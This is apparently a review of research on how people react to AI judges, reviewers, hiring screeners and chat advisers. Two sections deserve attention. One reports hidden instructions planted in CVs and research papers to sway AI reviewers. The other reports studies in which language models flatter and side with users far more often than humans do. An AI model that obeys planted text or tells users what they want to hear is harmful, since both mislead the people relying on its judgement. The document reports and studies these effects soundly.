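When *p* is 70% and three AIs split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. If all three agree, they are right 93% of the time. If five split three to two, the majority is again right 70% of the time. Adding AIs therefore provides more evidence only if it widens the majority's lead.

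The real AIs had learned from the same data and probably shared some mistakes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent AIs would have been. Some participants trusted it too much. Those who had initially judged an income correctly kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when the AIs were split. Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomize when the AIs agreed, so the unanimous and split cases may also have differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

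Participants showed little sign of normative conformity. Their average ratings of pressure from the AIs were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure clearly switched more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, and that link could easily be due to chance. In a second study, presenting the AIs as more human-like did not increase the pressure. The AIs never reacted to the final answer, so participants had little reason to fear their disapproval.

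In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss a factual claim and a question of values with three AI agents in a group chat. Either all three agents opposed the participant, one opposed while two agreed, or one opposed at first and the others joined it later. On factual claims, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents were opposed from the start. On questions of values, opinions moved less, and the differences between the three conditions were less consistent.

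This suggests informational conformity, because agreement among agents is better evidence about facts than about what a person should value. But three opponents can also make more counterarguments than one, so the arguments themselves may have changed people's minds. Agreement did not always persuade people. Some participants suspected the agents were following a script and held their original view more firmly. Others dismissed agents that supported them as "yes-men".

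Lee and Lee always used three agents, so their experiment tests the effect of how many agents disagree, not the effect of group size. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of agents and found that groups changed people's opinions on social issues more than a single agent did. Participants also reported more pressure to conform when they faced several agents, especially agents that disagreed with them. This is more direct evidence of normative conformity to software, but it relies on self-reports, and a larger group may also have offered more arguments.

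The number of agents may also affect how people treat each one. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents exchanged descriptions in pairs over 40 rounds. People were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. People may have wanted to fit in with the agents, or may simply have seen which description was becoming the most common.

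### Influence that ratings of the AI miss

Several of these conclusions about motives rely on people's own accounts of what influenced them, which can be unreliable. In the 2018 card game, a third of the participants who couldn't see the robots' choices before making their own still said they had changed answers because of the robots.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) measured both what people did and what they thought of the AI. They asked 240 people to rank three unnamed drug companies as investments, discuss the ranking with a chatbot, and rank the companies again. The information came from real companies and could support any order. The software assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own ranking.

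For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income and values. Independently of this, it matched its tone to half the participants' personalities. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

When the chatbot used personal details, the share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. The odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the chatbot's tone to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings.

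The experiment does not show that people feared the chatbot's disapproval. The chatbot reminded them that the decision was theirs and never asked them to change it. Personal details may simply have made its arguments seem more relevant.

Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed any of seven ratings of the chatbot, including its correctness, intelligence, likeability and trustworthiness. Small changes could have been missed, because with 120 people on each side of the comparison, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.36 or larger on a single rating. The effect on rankings, converted to the same scale, was only about 0.4.

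Participants reported feeling more influenced when the chatbot used personal details, but this difference did not show up when they were asked whether they trusted or liked it. A company that tracks only trust and satisfaction could therefore miss that its assistant is changing people's decisions. Users who notice the influence may still follow the advice.

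## Field data from umpires, job applicants and programmers under AI review

Most of the experiments so far were short and paid small sums. Field data record people's ordinary work, where mistakes can have larger consequences and the same machine may be in use for months. Some of these data come from algorithmic review, in which a system checks a human decision afterwards and can expose or reverse it.

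Testing whether it matters that the reviewer is a machine requires a comparison with a human reviewer who is equally fast and strict. The data from tennis, baseball and the programming site GitHub do not allow this comparison, because each introduced machine review where there had been less review or none. These data can show that people respond to review, but not that they would have responded differently to a human reviewer. Some hiring experiments come closer, because they changed only what applicants were told about the assessor.

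### Tennis officials and Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis began using Hawk-Eye review in March 2006. Officials still called each ball in or out, but a player who disagreed could challenge the call. Hawk-Eye's camera system then reconstructed where the ball had landed, and a large screen showed the result to the players and the crowd. Each player had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the official was right.

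In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) compared officials' original calls with and without Hawk-Eye review. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the team could check calls from both periods against its recordings. They analysed 698 men's matches, 109 of them from before review began.

Officials became more willing to call close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

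Neither change is certain, because only seven tournaments in the data came before review. The rise is borderline (p = 0.052) and the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). The contrast between the two sides of the line is clearer, with the change just outside it 14.5 points higher than the average change in the first 40 mm inside it (p = 0.034). In an analysis of only the tournaments observed both with and without review, the contrast shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

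### Why officials might prefer one mistake to another

Correcting a wrong "in" call was usually simple because the challenger normally won the point. A wrong "out" call was harder to correct because it had stopped the rally. If Hawk-Eye showed that the ball was in, the chair umpire had to judge whether the other player could have returned it, then award the point or order a replay. Hawk-Eye couldn't make that judgment, so the players had something new to dispute.

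An official who wants to avoid such disputes should call "in" more often, even without seeing the ball any better. Suppose the official thinks the ball landed in with probability *p*. Let c_I be the cost to the official of a mistaken "in" call and c_O the cost of a mistaken "out" call. The expected costs are:

calling "in": (1 − *p*) × c_I

calling "out": *p* × c_O

Calling "in" is the cheaper choice when

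*p* > c_I / (c_I + c_O)

If both mistakes are equally bad for the official, the threshold for calling a ball "in" is a 1/2 chance that it was in, so the official makes the more likely call. If review makes a mistaken "out" call twice as bad, the threshold falls to 1/3. An official who thinks a ball has a 40% chance of being in would then switch from "out" to "in", although the ball was probably out. Over 100 such balls, this official would make 60 mistakes instead of 40, but none would be mistaken "out" calls.

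Officials did get worse at calling serves that landed within 20 mm of the line. Their overall error rate on these serves rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. Serves are much faster than other shots, so concentrating harder may have helped officials less.

The consequences of a mistake for an official also depend on how often it comes to light. Within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. An official who cared only about the number of reversals would therefore have started calling more balls "out". If a dislike of reversals explains the shift toward "in" calls, officials must have minded a reversed "out" call at least 1.6 times as much as a reversed "in" call (33.8 divided by 21.6).

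Officials who cared about getting the final result right would also have moved towards calling "in", because challenges were more likely to correct a wrong "in" call. If they considered the two kinds of uncorrected mistake equally bad, the correction rates alone would lower the threshold for calling "in" from 50% to about 46%, a smaller shift that can occur without embarrassment.

Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling too many balls out. Mistaken "out" calls were about one and a half times as common as mistaken "in" calls before review, but almost equally common with it. A leading official of the time told the researchers that umpires had not been instructed to call more balls in, so any learning probably came from experience.

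After a reversal, officials' close calls later in the match moved away from the kind of mistake they had just made. Each reversed "out" call moved them 8.9 points further than each reversed "in" call did. This fits both explanations, because officials would respond this way if they feared disputes or if they were discovering a habit of calling "out" too often.

### Whether officials took less care

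Almog and colleagues found no sign that tennis umpires tried less hard when they knew a machine would catch their mistakes, although some caption writers may have made less effort for ChatGPT. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the error rate of the original calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review after adjusting for differences between matches, but the change was not statistically significant.

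The unadjusted figures show how the officials' behaviour and the corrections combined:

| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes corrected after a challenge | – | 3.44 |
| Mistakes left standing | 13.89 | 9.02 |

If officials had made the same calls as before, and challenges had corrected the same share of each kind of mistake, 10.20 mistakes would have remained. The change in officials' calls therefore accounts for about 1.2 of the 4.9 mistakes that disappeared. A tournament that tested Hawk-Eye on old matches would have missed this benefit.

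The same response could be a drawback in other workplaces. If an uncorrected "in" mistake were more than about four times as harmful as an uncorrected "out" mistake, the shift towards "in" would make review less valuable than a test on old decisions suggests. A bank or hospital that introduces algorithmic review therefore needs to know both how many mistakes the system will catch and which ones its staff will start to avoid.

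Television replays had already exposed officials' mistakes before 2006. AI review added immediate reversal and a public display in the stadium, and Almog and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a response to an algorithm from a response to review in general. They excluded clay courts because the data don't show which calls umpires changed after checking the mark left by the ball. Clay might otherwise have been a useful comparison, because umpires there already had a way to review calls.

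### Baseball's challenge system

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter advance to first base. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge these calls. A camera system then gives a final ruling in front of the crowd. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

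The league had experimented with automated calls since 2019. According to *Inside Baseball* (2026), players, managers and fans strongly preferred a challenge system over full automation in a 2024 league survey. Among fans, 47% preferred the challenge system, 30% preferred human umpires alone and 23% preferred full automation.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to 2026 in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*. By 24 August 2026, players had made 8,447 challenges, about four per game, and 53.6% overturned the umpire's call.

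For each edge of the strike zone, the team estimated the boundary at which umpires were equally likely to call a ball or a strike, and how sharply their calls changed around it. An umpire who sees pitches more accurately should have a sharper boundary, whereas one who has only become more reluctant to call strikes will have a boundary further in.

Umpires' calls were already changing before 2026, so Lee and colleagues extended the trend from the previous eleven seasons to that year. The actual 2026 boundary was closer to the automated zone than projected, except at the top edge, and about as sharp as projected. As in tennis, the main change was in where officials placed the boundary.

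On straight fastballs close to the edge of the automated zone, umpires called strikes on 41.9% of pitches outside the zone in 2015–2025 and 25.0% in 2026. They called balls on about 15% of those inside the zone in both periods. For changeups, a slower pitch, mistaken strikes fell by half, but the share of pitches inside the zone called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

These figures can't show that the prospect of review caused the shift, because the league changed the definition of the strike zone at the same time. The old rulebook zone was three-dimensional, and its height depended on the batter's stance. The new one is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. Lee and colleagues measured every season against this rectangle, so the shift doesn't come from a change in how they measured calls. But umpires who were only following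 the new definition would also have moved their calls towards it. Some of the earlier "errors" may have been correct under the old rules.

Every umpire started using the new strike zone and the challenge system at the same time, so no group had only one of them. A comparison within the 2026 season avoids this problem because the definition of the zone stayed the same.

Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls after successful challenges with their calls after unsuccessful ones. When the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires became more willing to call strikes at the edge of the strike zone where the pitch was, and this lasted for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). When it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to become less willing, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.145). Their calls at the other edges showed no clear change, so the umpires seem to have responded to the particular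 correction rather than becoming more cautious everywhere.

Neither response was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out smaller lasting effects. The short duration suggests that a single correction does little to retrain an umpire. In tennis, by contrast, the tendency to call close balls in grew over the months after review began. The constant possibility of reversal, or many corrections together, may have a more lasting effect than one correction.

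Almog and colleagues also cite Michopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when the pressure from challenges is uneven. A change in the definition of the zone can't easily explain that result either.

### Old habits of umpires

Umpires treated some mistakes as worse than others long before automated review could overturn their calls. Green and Daniels analysed over a million pitches from 2009 to 2011 in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*. When a batter already had two strikes, and one more would put them out, the probability of a called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners of the zone. Umpires seemed reluctant to end a batter's turn with a doubtful call, which corresponds to giving a mistaken strike more weight in the threshold formula.

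Umpires kept this habit after challenges were introduced. In 2026, they still used the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when he had two strikes and no balls. In both situations, the edge of the zone was further in than the earlier trend predicted.

Umpires' favouritism towards famous players seems to have weakened. Before 2026, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with repeated All-Star selections, which helped those batters, but the gap between them and other batters narrowed in 2026. A new zone based on height might have contributed, but an older study, *Strike Three*, also found less favouritism under scrutiny. Umpires called more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity only where few people were likely to notice, such as in poorly attended games and in ballparks without computerised monitoring. A large crowd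 had a similar effect to computerised monitoring, so the umpires seem to have responded to being watched rather than to machines in particular.

Players still leave many wrong calls unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it about 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side about 31% to 65% of the time. Umpires therefore get feedback only on the calls that players choose to challenge.

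### Job applicants who leave

Job applicants can respond to AI evaluation by withdrawing, an option tennis officials didn't have under Hawk-Eye review if they wanted to keep working at the tournament. Laboratory studies of how applicants present themselves miss these withdrawals because they mostly observe people who have already agreed to take part.

In the experiment that compared AI and human scores of recorded interviews, Avery and colleagues also measured how many applicants continued to the next stage. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. A control group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. Others had to do a live online interview or a recorded one-way interview.

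For the one-way interviews, the researchers had some applicants record video and others only audio. Within each format, some applicants were told that an AI would evaluate their answers and others that the hiring team would.

| Next step | Assessor | Applicants | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm interest | – | 667 | 85% |
| Live online interview | Human | 94 | 68% |
| One-way audio interview | Human | 653 | 44% |
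| One-way audio interview | AI | 643 | 42% |
| One-way video interview | Human | 598 | 39% |
| One-way video interview | AI | 641 | 36% |

The interview format deterred far more applicants than AI assessment did. One-way interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 points overall, compared with 17 points for live interviews. Telling applicants that an AI would assess them reduced it by only about 3 points, with a margin of error from a drop of roughly 7 points to a rise of 1, so this effect could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

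Part of the 45-point difference comes from the ordinary effort of doing an interview, since clicking a link takes almost none. The comparison with live interviews is fairer, but the live group had only 94 people. One-way interviews also removed more than just weak candidates. Among applicants with a college degree, 87% of the control group continued, compared with 41% of those who had to record an interview.

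To find out why, Avery and colleagues asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine being invited to either a one-way or a live interview. People thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants when the interview was one-way, but only 21% when it was live. They also rated the one-way interview as less fair (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10). Both beliefs were associated with a lower stated likelihood of completing the interview. People expected the two formats to take about the same effort.

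These answers suggest that applicants judge their chances partly by the interview format. A live interview takes up a recruiter's time, so an invitation implies that the employer is seriously interested. Software can record thousands of interviews cheaply, so an invitation to a recorded one is less encouraging.

### Men and women under an AI assessor

An average effect close to zero can hide opposite responses in different groups. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports an earlier field experiment with 726 applicants for a web developer job, who had to type answers to five questions. Everyone received the same emails and online form, except that some versions named AI software as the assessor and others named the hiring team.

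Overall, 52.5% of applicants completed the interview when the AI was evaluating it and 58.3% when the hiring team was, which isn't a significant difference. But women were more likely to complete it for the AI (roughly 70%, compared with 52% for the hiring team), while men were less likely to (roughly 48%, compared with 60%).

This is strong evidence that the label can matter, because nothing else differed between the groups. It doesn't show that people generally dislike machines. In a separate survey of 129 technology workers, women expected more bias against themselves from a human team than from an AI, while men expected about the same from both. Women may therefore have seen the AI as a fairer judge. This is another lay belief about what an AI rewards, and it affected whether people applied.

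The size of the effect is uncertain. Only about a quarter of the applicants were women, and the increase among them could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 33 points.

In the larger experiment from 2026, the team found no sign that men and women responded differently to the four versions, although women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one-way interviews. The results may differ from those of the first experiment because applicants spoke their answers instead of typing them, or because of the choice of jobs, since most applicants for one of the three were women. Attitudes to AI may also have changed between early 2022, when the first experiment ended, and the spring of 2024, when the second began. The difference between men and women remains a promising finding from one study until somebody repeats the first experiment in its original form.

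### Interviews led by an AI

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer.

Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reproduces an earlier summary of the experiment, which reports that 18% more applicants started the job after AI-led interviews than after human-led ones, and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Applicants rated the quality of the interview and the recruiter similarly in both cases.

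Humans assessed the applicants throughout, so the results don't show how people behave when an AI assesses them. Applicants may have spoken more freely to the AI, or the AI may have asked better or more consistent questions. Some applicants may also have assumed that the AI was judging them.

The team let a third group of applicants choose their interviewer, and nearly four in five chose the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. They may have done so because they could book an AI interview sooner, not because they trusted the AI more or feared it less. But technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and applicants found the AI's manner less natural.

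The fact that many applicants dropped out of one-way interviews therefore doesn't mean that people avoid every automated interview. Applicants may find it more worthwhile to talk to an AI that replies than to a screen that records them. However, the experiments involved different jobs. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes the voice interviews as part of hiring for customer service positions, and those applicants may have different expectations from programmers and designers.

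### Programmers and an AI code reviewer

Many programmers on GitHub propose code changes to projects run by other people, called maintainers, who decide whether to accept the changes. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI that comments on proposed changes within minutes. Maintainers still make the final decision.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who used the AI reviewer with 1,902 who didn't, from March 2024 to February 2026. Submissions from human accounts rose sharply in the first month after a maintainer adopted it, then returned to their previous level and later fell below the comparison group's. Submissions from automated accounts rose steadily.

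Over the whole period, maintainers who used the tool had about 10% more submissions to review. Submissions from human accounts also became smaller, on average adding about 14% fewer lines of code and changing about a third fewer files.

Xu and colleagues suggest that fast feedback at first encouraged people to contribute, and that some later became more cautious or left the work to bots. Smaller submissions could be a sensible adaptation, because an AI reviewer may handle a short, self-contained change better than a large one. The tool's speed advantage was smaller for larger submissions. But nobody asked the programmers why they changed what they submitted, or whether they felt judged.

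Maintainers chose whether to adopt the reviewer, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A maintainer who expects a wave of submissions has a good reason to turn the tool on, and the wave would then look like an effect of the tool. The team compared each maintainer's activity before and after adoption, which controls for permanent differences between projects but not for the timing of adoption.

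The steady rise in bot submissions is another reason for caution. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, such as proposing an update when a certain event occurs, so they can't react to whether the reviewer is an AI or a human. Somebody must have set them up, so projects that adopted the AI reviewer may have been automating other work at the same time, which could also explain why people submitted less.

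Xu and colleagues could see only which account submitted the work, so some of the work from human accounts may have come from AI. A programmer whose coding assistant produces several small changes would look like someone adapting to the reviewer.

Even if the reviewer did cause the changes, its speed may have mattered more than the fact that it was an AI. Volunteers often wait a long time for a busy maintainer to respond, and a human who answered every submission within minutes might have attracted the same initial rush. To test this, projects would need to offer equally quick comments, some labelled as coming from an AI and others as coming from a human.

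## What people say they do to satisfy an AI evaluator

The GitHub data show what programmers submitted after an AI began reviewing their code, but not what they were thinking. In surveys and interviews, researchers can ask people what they believed about their evaluator and what they did in response.

### Applicants who suspected an algorithm

Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had applied for jobs through Equalture, a company that assesses applicants with games. Equalture had not told them whether a human or an algorithm would assess them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their guesses averaged 4.69, leaning towards an algorithm. They also rated how much they had adjusted their behaviour accordingly.

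Applicants who suspected an algorithm more strongly said they had adjusted more. The correlation was weak, at 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.18), though the sample was large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Suspicion accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in reported adjustment. If answers follow bell curves, about 54% of the more suspicious half would report above-average adjustment, compared with 46% of the less suspicious half.

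Single survey questions are imprecise, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Even if the true correlation were twice the measured one, it would account for less than 6% of the differences.

The link may also have nothing to do with algorithms. Some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale, and nervous applicants may be both more suspicious and more careful. Because of the wording, an applicant who was sure that a human was judging, and tried hard to please them, could also report a strong adjustment. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that people adjust little to algorithms, since they may adjust a lot to any assessor.

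### How many jobseekers say they write for software

A survey by the British jobs site CV-Library found that almost three in ten jobseekers write their CVs and cover letters for AI recruiting software, about three times as many as a year earlier. The Global Recruiter's *Candidates writing for AI, not recruiters* (2026) and Jones's *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests* (2026), written for the Press Association, both report this survey, so they aren't independent evidence.

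The business reviews site Clutch got a much higher figure. HRO Today's *How Job Seekers Are Using AI* reports that 80% of jobseekers in Clutch's survey had altered their writing style to get past AI screening. Someone who adds a few phrases from the job advertisement might say they changed their style, but not that they wrote their CV for a machine. The two companies may also have reached different kinds of jobseekers.

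Neither figure shows how much people changed. People also tailored their CVs to human recruiters long before AI screening, so a survey would need to ask about both recruiters and AI to show the additional effect of AI.

Surveys are better evidence of what people believe and fear. HR Dive reports that 77% of 1,001 American jobseekers surveyed by the jobs site Monster worried that software would filter out their CV before a human saw it. CPA Practice Advisor's *Ghost Jobs Still Haunting 67% of Job Seekers, Report Finds* describes another survey, in which 53% felt confident that their CV suited the software that employers use to manage applications and 50% said they didn't understand how that software works, so at least a few people must have given both answers.

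Their fear is partly justified, but surveys of employers disagree about how far:

- In a CV-Library survey, 83% of recruiters used AI in hiring but only 28% relied on it to screen applications, according to Her Agenda's *AI Is Filtering Out Top Candidates In Hiring, Recruiters Admit* (2026).
- In Resume Genius' *Hiring Insights Report*, 37% of hiring managers let software screen out applications using criteria they had set, while 49% still reviewed CVs personally and used the software to flag, rank or organise them.
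- In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% of employers said AI rejects some candidates before any human review, although only 14% said it rejects more than half.

Some of the difference comes from the questions, since a fixed rule that rejects anyone without a required licence needn't involve AI. Resume Genius and MyPerfectResume also sell help with CVs, so they benefit when applicants are worried. *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, confirms that some employers use software to score and rank CVs, mostly for graduate jobs and jobs that attract many applicants.

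### Workarounds in recorded interviews

Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, asked what applicants do when they record interview answers for an AI. They collected 18,285 posts, comments and replies from 11 Reddit forums, then interviewed 17 people, mostly students, who had been through such interviews.

Nine of the 17 interviewees said they deliberately used keywords, and five said they exaggerated their energy or expressions, for example by forcing a smile or holding eye contact. Some memorised answers. One had prepared "like a hackathon", with a calm face and keywords ready, because the system couldn't ask follow-up questions. Another imitated an American accent because they feared the software would transcribe their own badly.

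In 26 Reddit entries, people described using outside help, such as having a chatbot write their answers or a synthetic voice deliver them. Some felt guilty but thought the system was already unfair.

Applicants had different ideas about what the AI would reward. One interviewee left out nuance because the system seemed unable to handle it, a belief similar to the one behind the AI assessment effect. The people who forced smiles apparently expected the AI to reward warmth, or the appearance of it. Others couldn't decide whether to supply keywords or speak naturally because they didn't know whether a human would watch the recording.

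Some neurodivergent applicants found this guessing especially hard. An interviewee with ADHD spent more time preparing how to act, including when to pause, smile or look at the lens, than how to answer. An autistic Reddit user rehearsed every word because they feared the system would judge them as "wrong just for being me".

These accounts can't show how common the workarounds are. Strategic self-presentation was the theme of 38% of the relevant entries in a forum about interviews but 11% in a forum critical of work, so the overall figure depends heavily on which forums researchers choose. People who write about beating a system may also exaggerate how clever they were, while people who lied to an employer may not post about it.

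Applicants gave limits on retrying as one reason for using outside help. In a follow-up with 180 people, Sakib and colleagues tested interviews that let users edit their answers, re-record them, or do both. Other groups received different kinds of feedback. Editing made people feel more in control and more competent. They found re-recording useful but sometimes frustrating, and having both options made it harder to decide what to do. The team measured how people felt about these features but not whether they became more honest.

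### Freelancers who couldn't work out their score

Freelancers on an online platform live with their rating for years, whereas a job applicant may face a particular AI only once. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) examines how freelancers respond when they can see their score but not the criteria behind it. Rahman spent more than three years interviewing freelancers, studying archives and observing a platform as a registered user.

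The platform originally used a five-star rating, but workers found ways to game it and nearly everyone had close to five stars. To tell workers apart, the platform then introduced an algorithm with secret criteria. Marxist Sociology Blog's *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman's own summary, describes ratings that rose, fell or stayed the same after a project, sometimes falling when the worker could see nothing wrong. The platform offered no appeal, and even the most successful freelancers couldn't work out the rules. When some thought they had, the algorithm changed or other workers reported a different experience.

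Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their score, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their response depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had fallen. Those who relied on it and whose scores had fallen tried to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, although this could get their account suspended. Those who relied on it less looked for work through other channels, but had trouble finding comparable clients.

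Some freelancers contacted fewer clients or undervalued their own work to avoid being penalised by an algorithm, according to research by Bucher and colleagues (2021) cited in Bellesia's *Algorithms and their Affordances* (2023).

Secrecy therefore made the ratings harder to game, but it also drove some people away, and the platform earned nothing from deals made elsewhere. Rahman's interviews are good evidence of why individuals made these choices. They can't show whether secret ratings by human managers would have produced the same reactions, and frustration at being graded on unknown criteria doesn't depend on who gives the grade.

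### Attempts to sway an AI reader

Paddy Lambros, who runs an AI career company, told Fortune (2025) that applicants can find advice on social media about tricking AI filters. Much of what people describe is ordinary rewriting, such as repeating the language of the job advertisement. A human reader can see the rewritten text and judge whether it is true.

Hidden instructions are meant for the software, not for a human reader. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the hiring platform Greenhouse had found some kind of trick in an estimated 1% of the CVs it handled in the first half of that year. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. One of the researchers defended the practice as a response to "lazy reviewers" who use AI.

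These cases are stronger evidence of behaviour than survey answers, because the instructions are in the documents. They don't show whether the instructions worked, and searches miss instructions that people hid well.

### Whether people guess the criteria correctly

The campaign group Privacy International posed as an employer to find out how recruitment software scores CVs. For *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, it used free trials of two platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It created ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then applied to each with the same CV under a different test name.

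Talenteria gave identical CVs scores ranging from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer job and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist job. Its AI video interview for the legal officer job also scored identical scripted answers from 4.9 to 6.0.

Talenteria (2026) replied that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. The objection is reasonable because Privacy International did not ask any recruiters to score the CVs twice. The company also said it had since updated its models and scoring, so the current version may behave differently. Manatal did not reply.

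Privacy International then had ChatGPT write a CV from the wording of each job advertisement, and submitted the CVs without corrections. The technologist CV still had a placeholder in place of the degree. On Talenteria, that CV scored 4.4 once and 4.57 every other time, always more than a point above the best score for the human-written CV. On Manatal, most of the human-written technologist CVs scored 28%, while identical copies of the ChatGPT version scored between 55% and 78%.

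The gap between the two CVs is too large and consistent to be explained by random variation in the scores, but it doesn't show that the software prefers AI-written text itself. Privacy International suggests that keyword matching may be the reason, and a CV built from the job advertisement may also claim more of the skills the employer asked for. To separate these explanations, a study would need CVs that describe the same qualifications in different words, written with and without AI, and more than one CV of each kind per job.

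Applicants who copy the advertisement's language therefore seem to have guessed correctly about these two systems, at least when they were tested. This doesn't support the broader belief that AI rewards analytical people, which would have misled applicants assessed by the commercial system Lakhiwal and colleagues used.

Random variation also makes it hard for applicants to learn from experience. If an employer had rejected every CV that scored below 6, a threshold Privacy International used in a later test, two of the ten identical legal officer CVs would have failed. An applicant who failed, changed one sentence and applied again would probably pass, and might credit the new sentence even if it had made no difference. One autistic Reddit user in the study by Sakib and colleagues heard nothing back from employers after writing without AI, but got calls after using it to polish the wording.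 The software may have scored the polished wording higher, or the user may just have been luckier the second time.

Even a correct guess about what the AI favours may stop helping applicants once everyone makes it. Daniel Chait, who runs Greenhouse, told Fortune that employers end up unable to tell applicants apart. If every CV repeats the job advertisement's wording, that wording gives no one an advantage, but an applicant who leaves it out may still lose points.

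## Experiments in which a chat assistant judges the user

Job applicants may get an interview by correctly guessing what recruitment software rewards, but no job or payment depends on a chat assistant's opinion about whether someone was wrong to leave their brother off a guest list. If people respond only to incentives, that opinion should affect them only when it tells them something useful.

In an early study of this question, *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) asked whether people are susceptible to flattery from a computer and whether it affects them as flattery from a human does. They gave each of 41 people one of three kinds of feedback during a task shared with a computer. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Praise for a task is also a milder judgement than a verdict on how someone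 treated a friend.

Recent experiments are much larger, and in many of them an assistant discusses the user's behaviour. Most are about sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or excuse the user more than the facts justify.

### When the assistant takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often language models side with the user. On general requests for advice, 11 models endorsed the user's actions in about 87% of the replies that took a clear position, compared with 39% for human replies. The team excluded the majority of replies, which took no clear position.

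They then recruited 800 Americans who had been in a conflict similar to one of four examples, such as upsetting a sibling by not inviting them to a small party. Participants described their side of the conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two assistants. Both ran on GPT-4o but had different instructions.

An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), includes the instructions for the two assistants. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to be polite and empathetic, and neither could suggest a step such as apologising unless the user asked about it.

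Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of themselves. Together, the last three ratings measured willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows the differences on 7-point scales (0 to 7 for trust). The effect sizes are rough conversions of the published statistics.

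| Rating | Affirming minus disapproving assistant | 95% confidence interval | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 | 0.27 |
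| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 | 0.31 |

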